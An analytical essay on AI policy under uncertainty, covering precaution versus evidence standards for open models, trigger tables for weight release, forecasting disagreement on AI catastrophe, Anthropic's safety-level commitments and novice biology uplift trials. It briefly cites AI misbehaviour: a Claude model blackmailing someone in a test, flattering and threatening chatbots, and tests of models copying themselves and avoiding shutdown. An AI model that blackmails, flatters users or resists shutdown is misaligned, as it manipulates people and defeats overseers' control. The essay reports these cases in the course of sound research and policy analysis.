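Narayanan and Kapoor have an answer that doesn't depend on the arithmetic. They think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants a restriction has to justify the estimate behind it. Their example is restrictions on open models, where the people harmed by the restriction may not accept the forecast. This is a serious argument against restricting open models on the basis of a survey about extinction. It is weaker against precautions based on the risk of cyberattacks or biological misuse, since researchers can test models for relevant abilities and compare the results with what people could already do.

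The AI Frontiers guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) applies the high standard to open release. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Otherwise, it warns, businesses and public agencies will have to rent their most important tools from a handful of companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". As a sign of how much people value open models, it cites the roughly 338,000 adapted versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen models that developers have shared.

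The concern about dependence is reasonable, but the number doesn't measure what people would lose under a restriction. Those 338,000 versions come from models that are already public, and they would all remain available under a rule against publishing more capable ones. The essay also claims that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". That is hard to reconcile with several developers' admission, the same year, that they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Although the admission isn't evidence that the models gave such help, it doesn't support the essay's confidence that the advantages were negligible.

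A rule of "permit first, restrict on evidence" works much better for products that can be recalled. The essay compares AI with groceries and electricity, which nobody would accept restrictions on without specific evidence of harm. A shop can take contaminated food off its shelves, but the essay concedes that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a dangerous ability after its release.

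### The case against waiting for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks, because the evidence they have is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can detect a model that insults an ethnic group more easily than one that subtly describes its members in less favourable terms.

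A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and those successes were partly why engineers neglected safety warnings. Anyone who looked only at past flights would have been most confident just before the disaster.

Casper and colleagues also think that industries have often called for more evidence to delay regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in 2024, describes two of the best-documented examples. Tobacco companies publicly stressed the uncertainty about whether smoking was harmful while their own research confirmed that it was. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps, but in 1980 the institute published a booklet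 that played down the risks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues say they aren't accusing AI companies of the same motives.

These histories show that people can abuse a demand for evidence. But people remember tobacco and climate change because the dangers were real, so these cases don't show that the demand is usually wrong. Someone who had asked for more evidence about saccharin in 1977 would have been right, despite sounding much like a tobacco lobbyist. Casper and colleagues print an extract from a 2024 letter opposing the California bill next to statements about tobacco from 1965 and climate change from 1990, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking, but it isn't evidence of whether the bill was a good idea.

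They also criticise the 2024 call for a high standard for not listing five of its seventeen authors' ties to companies, including Meta and several AI start-ups. A note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should know about such ties, but critics should still answer the argument on its merits.

Some biases favour precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Commercial interests can also favour regulation. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing and export controls, which are easier for developers of closed models to comply with. A government that tried to correct for bias would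 not know in advance which way to adjust.

Casper and colleagues' best argument is about incentives. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. If a government acts only on documented harm, and companies control most of the documents, a company does better by not looking for the harm, so evidence of even a real danger may never appear.

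### What the count of false alarms shows

It would help to know how often past precautions turned out to be unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner's review comes closest to such a count. They examined 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed that four were false alarms.

They found the 88 cases by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", following up references and websites, and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from just four publications. For each case, they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then reviews by national bodies, then individual studies. If expert panels disagreed, they generally did not count the case as a false alarm.

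Hansen and Tickner excluded many of the cases for reasons other than the danger being real. In some, regulators had not acted. The supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case was excluded. In others, the critics had overlooked a second danger or an intermediate response. Nitrites in cured meat can help form carcinogens, but they also prevent botulism, so American regulators decided in the 1970s not to ban them. They reduced the permitted amount and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the carcinogens.

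The review is therefore good evidence that critics' lists of needless regulations are unreliable, but poor evidence of how often precautions are needless, because it covers only those criticized in print. Critics may have picked the worst cases, which would make false alarms look too common. The strict definition of a false alarm makes them look too rare, because a needless restriction isn't confirmed as one until scientists are confident that the product was harmless.

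The four confirmed cases also have little in common with a ban on open models. One was a decision to vaccinate the whole American population against swine flu, and another was to plant extra corn in case of disease. The saccharin case involved a warning label. Only the fourth, the slow approval of food irradiation, kept a technology from people who wanted it.

Taking a precaution may have been a good decision even if the threat proves to be a false alarm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu strain similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford committed 135 million dollars to vaccines. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the country about 7 billion dollars and the 1968 pandemic 3.9 billion, so C/L was roughly 1.9 to 3.5 per cent. A new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, so officials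 had good reason to think the chance of one was higher than C/L.

The calculation assumes that the vaccine would have prevented the whole loss and harmed nobody, but the programme led to some deaths. It also leaves out the option of making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. One of the government's advisers suggested this, but the advisory committee never really discussed it. The director of the government's Center for Disease Control thought distribution would take too long. The programme may well have been better than doing nothing but worse than stockpiling.

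A government that acts on risks that each have a 2 per cent probability should expect about 49 in 50 of its precautions to prove unnecessary. That is a good record if the precautions impose little burden and the remaining one prevents a catastrophe. A very low rate of false alarms could mean that governments are waiting too long to act.

### Measures that produce evidence

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because many precautions restrict very little. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on publishing certain weights is substantive, while a requirement to test a model and report the results is mostly process. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is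 a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

A test can be worth running when the probability of danger is too low to justify a restriction. Suppose restricting a model means losing 10 points but prevents a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. The restriction is then justified only if the probability of danger, p, is above 10 per cent. Suppose also that testing means losing half a point, and that the test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models and raises no false alarms. If the government restricts every model the test identifies as dangerous, each restriction brings a net gain of 90 points. The test is therefore worthwhile if p × 0.6 × 90 is more than 0.5, which means p must be above about 0.9 per cent. Testing first is also better than restricting every model if p is below about 21 per cent. But if the government would ignore the result, the test only wastes half a point.

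Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation of this kind. Most of them require companies to write things down.

| Type of measure | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public institutions | Set up AI governance institutes |
| Records that developers must keep or submit | Register advanced models; describe their intended use and basic features; assess risks internally; obtain independent risk assessments; plan how to reduce risks; report on use after release; describe security; report computing resources; document shutdown procedures |
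| Scrutiny of those records | Give regulators full versions and the public redacted ones; let courts compare a company's records with its competitors' |
| Other duties and protections | Label AI-generated content; protect whistleblowers; report serious incidents |

By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five, while Britain had adopted only the first. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several governments have developed rules on transparency and incident reporting, but it is too early to know how useful these rules are.

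Supporters of a high standard accept much of this list. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues called for more transparency, reporting of harms after release and perhaps a register of capable models. AI Frontiers would, if necessary, require independent testing before release and a written explanation of the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which could include better reporting of ordinary AI failures. Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper were all in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

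Researchers still disagree about details. Many proposals apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and Bommasani, Arora and colleagues found no solid evidence for the particular limits governments had chosen. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, but reply that a badly placed limit on a reporting duty merely causes unnecessary paperwork. This is persuasive for a large company, but a university group that publishes a model may find an independent risk assessment much harder to afford.

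Another worry is that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers it was needed, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is a good answer as long as lawmakers read the reports fairly. A government that counted every reported incident as proof of danger but ignored the uses that went well would be collecting biased evidence.

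The California report takes a similar position, which it summarises as "trust but verify". It recommends that developers publish more about their safety practices, that independent evaluators and whistleblowers have legal protection, and that someone collect reports of harm. It doesn't endorse any particular bill. It warns that governments may have only a limited time to act, and gives the early internet as an example. Researchers were discussing the internet's security problems by the 1970s, but designers left many of them unfixed. In 1988, a student's experimental program disabled or disrupted 5 to 10 per cent of connected computers in a day.

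The California report also accepts many kinds of evidence, including simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. The principle is sound, but physicists could predict the explosion from a well-tested theory. AI researchers have no comparable theory linking a model's test scores to the number of people it would harm, so their predictions deserve less confidence.

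Evidence-producing measures are also less useful for open models, because the developer can't monitor other people's copies. It can still collect reports of incidents, but by then the model has already been released. Most of the useful evidence therefore has to come from tests before release, and a duty to test offers little protection if the developer is allowed to release the model regardless of the results.

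## Writing down in advance what would change the decision

The people in charge of a decision are more likely to accept a test result as a reason to change it if they said beforehand what result would be enough. Companies and governments often say what danger would make them impose a precaution, but not what evidence would let them lift it.

Suppose a developer keeps a model closed because it might help someone make a biological weapon, but doesn't say what evidence would change its decision. If a year passes without an attack, supporters of the restriction conclude that it worked, and opponents conclude that there was never any danger. If someone carries out an attack using another company's model, supporters say they were right to worry, and opponents say the restriction prevented nothing. In 2019, OpenAI similarly said that a partner's findings could change its plan for GPT-2 but didn't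 say which findings.

Hindsight makes the gap worse. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, then asked how likely each ending would have seemed beforehand. People tended to rate the ending they had been told as more likely, and the facts pointing towards it as more relevant. A committee that reviews a release after an incident is in much the same position. A worrying paragraph in an old test report will look like an obvious warning, even though it would have looked like needless worry after a quiet year.

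### Finding the assumptions a decision rests on

RAND developed a procedure for this while helping the United States Army plan up to thirty years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that planners had been extending current trends into the future, which works badly when the future is very uncertain. Under the new procedure, planners start from an existing plan and identify its assumptions.

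1. List the assumptions. An assumption is a claim about the future that the plan depends on, and it is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
2. Mark the ones that could fail within the planning period. Any plausible event that would break an assumption is enough to make it vulnerable.
3. Name a signpost for each vulnerable assumption. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less secure.
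4. Choose shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold, or to fail if that would be better.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption failing anyway.

Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the steps with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on dry weather, so a morning forecast of rain is a signpost. Phoning ahead to reserve a table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case the host's breaks down is a hedging action. The most dangerous assumption may be that the guest likes seafood, because the host never noticed making it. Dewar advises planners to concentrate on assumptions that are vulnerable and "load-bearing", meaning the plan's success depends heavily on them.

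To find out what might change, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job had become. An AI developer could ask its employees to do the same, imagining a shorter sleep. If several of them would ask whether companies that sell synthetic DNA now check every order, the release decision probably depends on the answer.

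Good signposts are hard to find because they have to be unambiguous and genuine. One Army plan assumed that the United States would remain the world's main peacekeeper. A United Nations intervention would count against that assumption, but Dewar and colleagues thought that even seven in a row would not be conclusive. Somebody has to judge how many instances for and against are enough. Reports of criminals using open models are also ambiguous, because one report shows that misuse happens but not that it is growing. A signpost also isn't genuine if an interested party can fake it. A developer that wants to publish could run an easy test, so an outside team's result is usually a better signpost than the developer's own.

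Dewar and colleagues also describe a success at the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high, but they might fall if European countries dropped an informal limit of 35 per cent on the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners therefore looked for people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, and identified Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. This is a good example of a specific early signpost, but people told the story after it had come true, and they rarely report signposts that led nowhere. Dewar and colleagues accept that no short-term trial could prove a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, which is a fairly weak test.

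### A trigger table for an open release

A signpost becomes a trigger when the developer also says what it will do if the signpost appears. Suppose a developer plans to offer a model through its own service for three months and then decide whether to publish the weights. It could loosen this plan by publishing them, perhaps early, or tighten it by holding them back for longer.

| Assumption behind the wait | Trigger to loosen | Trigger to tighten |
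|---|---|---|
| The model might help novices make a biological weapon | A laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success rules one out | Novices with a retrained copy succeed twice as often as novices with only the internet |
| Nothing as capable is free to download | A rival's open model does as well on the same tests after retraining | The best open model falls more than a year behind |
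| Outsiders could get more out of the weights than the developer has | An outside team with a million dollars gains less than 2 points on the biology tests | The outside team gains more than 10 points |
| Defenders need the time | Software maintainers have fixed 90 per cent of the serious flaws the model found | The number of unfixed flaws grows for two months running |
| Hosted and vetted access provides most of the benefit | More than a quarter of approved research projects stall for want of the weights | Fewer than one in twenty stall |

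The thresholds are invented, and a real developer would have to defend each one. Only some of the triggers concern how dangerous the model is. A rival's release, for example, matters because waiting then protects fewer people, even though the model is no safer.

Triggers can also conflict. If the novices succeed twice as often and a rival publishes an equally capable model in the same week, one row supports holding the weights and another supports releasing them. The developer should say in advance which prevails. Tightening is the better default because a developer can still release the weights later, but can't undo a release. For the same reason, a tightening trigger must be able to fire before release. After that, the developer can only hedge, for example by warning DNA suppliers and hospitals.

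A long list of triggers will also produce false alarms. If each of the five tightening triggers independently has a 10 per cent chance of firing by mistake, at least one will misfire about 41 per cent of the time. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and lead to pressure to relax it. A developer could require a second, independent measurement before it acts, which would cut the chance of at least one misfire to about 5 per cent. But a second measurement takes time and would miss some real warnings, so a first alarm should at least pause the countdown to publication.

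Mengesha also explains that companies resist writing such tables because precise triggers limit managers' discretion and leave them less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Someone also has to keep collecting the data, and without steady funding, monitoring declines into occasional checks that come too late to warn anyone.

### What would change the minds of people who disagree

Choosing triggers is harder when people disagree about whether there is a serious danger at all. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find observations that would bring two opposed groups closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024.

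The study used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The eleven participants who were worried about AI were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters" (skilled generalist forecasters) and two experts.

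They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than a trillion dollars a year. For eight weeks they argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each summarised the other's position. They and the researchers proposed about 250 candidate "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change somebody's forecast for 2100. The researchers asked all the participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes, and about an hour on each of the best four.

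| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
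| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Neither group moved much towards the other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, rather than the sceptics' arguments. Each group could list the other's best arguments accurately, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the deadlock. The sceptics worked for a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group.

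People may often resist changing their minds even when they run experiments together with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, in which about 34 per cent described a change of belief, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent gave an answer too complicated to classify.

The two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

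One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

A crux can matter for a decision even if it leaves most of the disagreement in place. For at least half of each group, the researchers found a question at least 5 to 10 per cent as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. In their example of such a question, someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent has a 20 per cent chance of getting an answer that lowers their estimate to 6.2 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance of getting one that raises it to 29.7 per cent. If a precaution is worthwhile only when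 the risk is above 10 per cent, this person would support it now but oppose it after the first answer.

The sceptics couldn't expect their estimates to move far, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can therefore expect at most a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked their cruxes by average effect, which favours events that are fairly likely. A list of triggers should also include what they call "red flags", events that would change minds drastically but probably won't happen.

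No single trigger is likely to satisfy both groups. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), while the sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power harmfully. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, but that is a poor trigger because everyone could end up waiting for everyone else.

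A usable trigger also has to specify the system, the test and the score, because people can interpret a loosely worded question differently. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a program that technically meets the definition. The same "yes" would then change their views by different amounts.

In the institute's 2022 tournament, the typical superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, earlier than either group expected. This is a reason not to rely heavily on either group's timing, but it wouldn't necessarily change a sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because progress in many AI abilities turned out to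 be a weak crux in the 2023 study.

### Whether either side could be proved wrong

The sceptics in the study wanted demonstrations more than theory. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) goes further and argues that the leading theory of AI catastrophe can't be tested at all. It criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

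Barnett and colleagues, who run a company that aims to automate work, ask for a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, and so could be proved wrong. They don't ask to see a murderous superintelligence. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence because developers trained it to sound friendly. By that reasoning, they say, nobody could trust a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since the cookies might be poisoned.

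The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people know from experience that colleagues rarely poison cookies but have no such experience with AI systems more capable than themselves. Training also rewards friendly-sounding answers, regardless of what produces them.

Others defend the pessimists by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. An amateur will lose to a strong chess program, even though nobody can predict the moves. But that prediction is based on many earlier games. Climate scientists who forecast conditions in 2100 can usually say something about 2040 as well, and it is fair to expect people who forecast an AI catastrophe to make nearer-term predictions too.

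Pessimists can also object that the optimists' theory is unfalsifiable. If a theory of catastrophe and a theory of safety predict the same events until it is too late to act, no observation before then can favour either, so calling one of them unfalsifiable is no reason to believe the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehaviour that they say a theory of "alien drives" predicts. The list includes a Claude model blackmailing someone in a test, the chatbot Grok making antisemitic statements, and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, hate and flatter, so the cases fit human drives better. Nobody had specified beforehand what would count as alien, so both sides could cite the same cases as evidence.

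Each side has said, at least in part, what would count against its view. The concerned forecasters said they would worry less if years of progress passed without any model showing that it could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Barnett and colleagues say a theory of alien drives would most naturally predict that people catch ordinary AIs plotting to kill everyone, but they say this rarely if ever happens. Regular discoveries of such plots would count against them. They also expect a long middle stage in which AI is too strong to control completely but too weak to take over, which would give developers time to find and fix problems. A sudden jump past that stage would contradict them, as would models that became harder to control despite repeated fixes.

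These conditions are of little use without dates and numbers. They also have to apply in both directions. If a model blackmailing someone raises the estimated danger, then a series of more capable models that don't blackmail anyone, in tests good enough to detect it, should lower the estimate. Likewise, anyone reassured by millions of friendly conversations should become less reassured after a failure.

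Barnett and colleagues are right that the book's theory makes too few predictions that could be proved wrong before extinction. That should limit anyone's confidence that extinction is nearly certain, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A developer deciding whether to release one model can often avoid this dispute, because the triggers for changing its decision concern what that model lets people do over the next few months.

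### Two commitments at Anthropic

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a specified level of ability, the company will apply specified safeguards before going further. Mengesha finds such triggers in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with promises to withhold a model if the safeguards aren't ready.

Anthropic's policy ties increasingly strict safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to increasingly dangerous abilities. In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer rule it out through testing, as it had for earlier models. It therefore added filters aimed at such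 weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

The wording of the condition determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. If a test is inconclusive, the rule "add safeguards if the model is dangerous" leaves the model without them, while "add safeguards unless the model is shown to be safe enough" requires them. The second rule is easier to justify for cheap filters than for withholding a model's weights.

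Anthropic said it would keep testing the model and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It didn't specify in the announcement what result would support that conclusion. Good evidence would be a trial in which novices with the unfiltered model do no better in a laboratory than novices without it, provided the trial is large enough to detect a difference. Even then, the result would not apply to a more capable successor.

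Mengesha notes that Anthropic has said it can also lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This trigger is clear, but it depends on what a competitor does and can be met without any new evidence that the capability is less dangerous.

The later case concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this acceleration, which applies if the company either observes it or expects it. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on progress it expected rather than progress it had already observed.

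Outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and Anthropic has reasons to make progress sound either faster or slower than it expects, because fast progress may please investors but worry regulators.

Acting on an expectation can be sensible. If a safeguard takes a year to build, a company that waits until it observes the danger will be a year late. But an expectation is harder to overturn than a measurement, because a company can keep expecting an acceleration indefinitely, while a new test can show that a model lacks an ability.

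An expected threshold therefore needs an expiry date and a prediction that could fail. For example, Anthropic could say that it will withdraw the finding if an outside evaluator estimates in November 2027 that its models are improving less than 1.5 times as fast as they did in 2025. It would also have to say how to count any slowdown it chose itself, because if it delayed training as a precaution, slower progress would not show that the original expectation was wrong.

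Mengesha proposes a shared registry in which developers, cloud companies and governments would state, before a crisis, what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Each could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The proposal is untested, and its triggers mostly concern responses to danger. The registry could also record what would make each participant end its response, with a similar penalty for ignoring that condition.

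## Judging what a study can show: trials of AI help in biology

A developer that has promised to publish a model if a trial finds no danger still has to judge whether the trial could have detected one. Studies of whether AI helps novices with biology are good examples because researchers have run them in several ways and got results that seem to conflict. These researchers use "uplift" to mean the improvement in a person's performance from using AI.

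Uplift is a difference, so a study needs a comparison group, usually people who have the internet but no AI. It also needs enough people to distinguish a real difference from chance. A study's statistical power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Readers also need to ask how closely the task resembles what an attacker would have to do, and which people, models and kinds of help the study left out.

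### The early studies

In a 2023 classroom exercise, people with no scientific training got biological information from chatbots that an attacker could use. But the exercise had no control group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Without one, we can't tell whether the participants would have found the information just as easily with a search engine.

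In RAND's 2024 study, 15 teams planned a biological attack on paper. RAND randomly gave some teams only the internet and others a language model as well, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were (p = 0.64). This p-value means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 64 per cent probability that the models were useless. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed moderate help. RAND also used models from summer 2023, which sometimes refused to answer.

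OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 was larger, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. It had a control group, although Gupta and colleagues list it among the studies without one. On ten-point scales, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. None of these gains was statistically significant. If the larger gain among experts was real, a study of novices alone would miss the people AI helps most.

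Both studies judged what people wrote, but someone with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an early attempt to test practical work. Employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked with biological materials tried a routine exercise with harmless bacteria, either with AI or with the internet only. The pilot had no more than ten participants, so it was more useful for learning how to run such a trial than for measuring uplift.

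### Active Site's laboratory trial

The non-profit Active Site ran a much larger laboratory trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

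The participants had eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, and three of them were the core of that work. The staff gave safety training and goals but no instructions, and they blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

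Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they could not pick a more flattering one later. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. In the main analysis, the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as not having finished. The researchers lowered the standard for one task after the trial, but before they knew who had used AI.

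| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Kept cells growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Kept cells growing, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
| Success at a typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result depends on only nine people. If two more AI users had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.18 instead of 0.79, and AI would have appeared to help. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So AI might have cut novices' chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them.

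### What the trial rules out and what it leaves open

A study has a null result when it shows no clear effect, either because there is no effect worth finding or because the study was too weak to find it. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected.

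They calculate that, with only 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeding, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent. By a standard approximation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A developer that had promised to publish its model's weights once a trial ruled out a doubling of novices' success could not have relied on this trial.

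The trial does rule out very large effects. Even 2.62 times the internet group's success rate is only about 17 per cent, so the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Many people had expected them to help a lot. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 forecasters made before they knew the results.

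| Median prediction | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the true success rate with AI had been 27 per cent, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. A trial too small to settle whether AI gives moderate help can therefore still be large enough to refute a common prediction. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

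There are also signs that AI helped somewhat. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an upper limit of 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the true ratio was above 1. The upper limit is the same as the one for the core tasks by coincidence, since the two were calculated separately. They chose this analysis after the trial, when researchers have more freedom to find what they hope for, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered.

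At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, the share of people who got that far was also higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people went through the steps in sequence, and a group that is ahead at one step will tend to be ahead at the next. The clearest gain was in keeping cells growing, which the AI group managed about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, so even if AI had no effect on any of them, there would be about a 19 per cent chance of at least one significant result. AI most likely helped novices to start procedures and get further through them. It remains unclear whether it also helped them finish the core tasks.

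### How realistic the trial was

The participants' work was easier than an attacker's would be in that they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or carry one project through all the tasks, which they did separately. But it was also harder, because they could not study at home or talk to anyone who knew the subject, and they had only eight weeks, while an attacker might spend much longer.

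Not everyone made full use of the AI. All participants had four hours of training in using it, and the AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent of them never uploaded an image. Better technique might have helped, although the people who used AI most did no better at the cell task than those who used it least. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that are hard to describe in text. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

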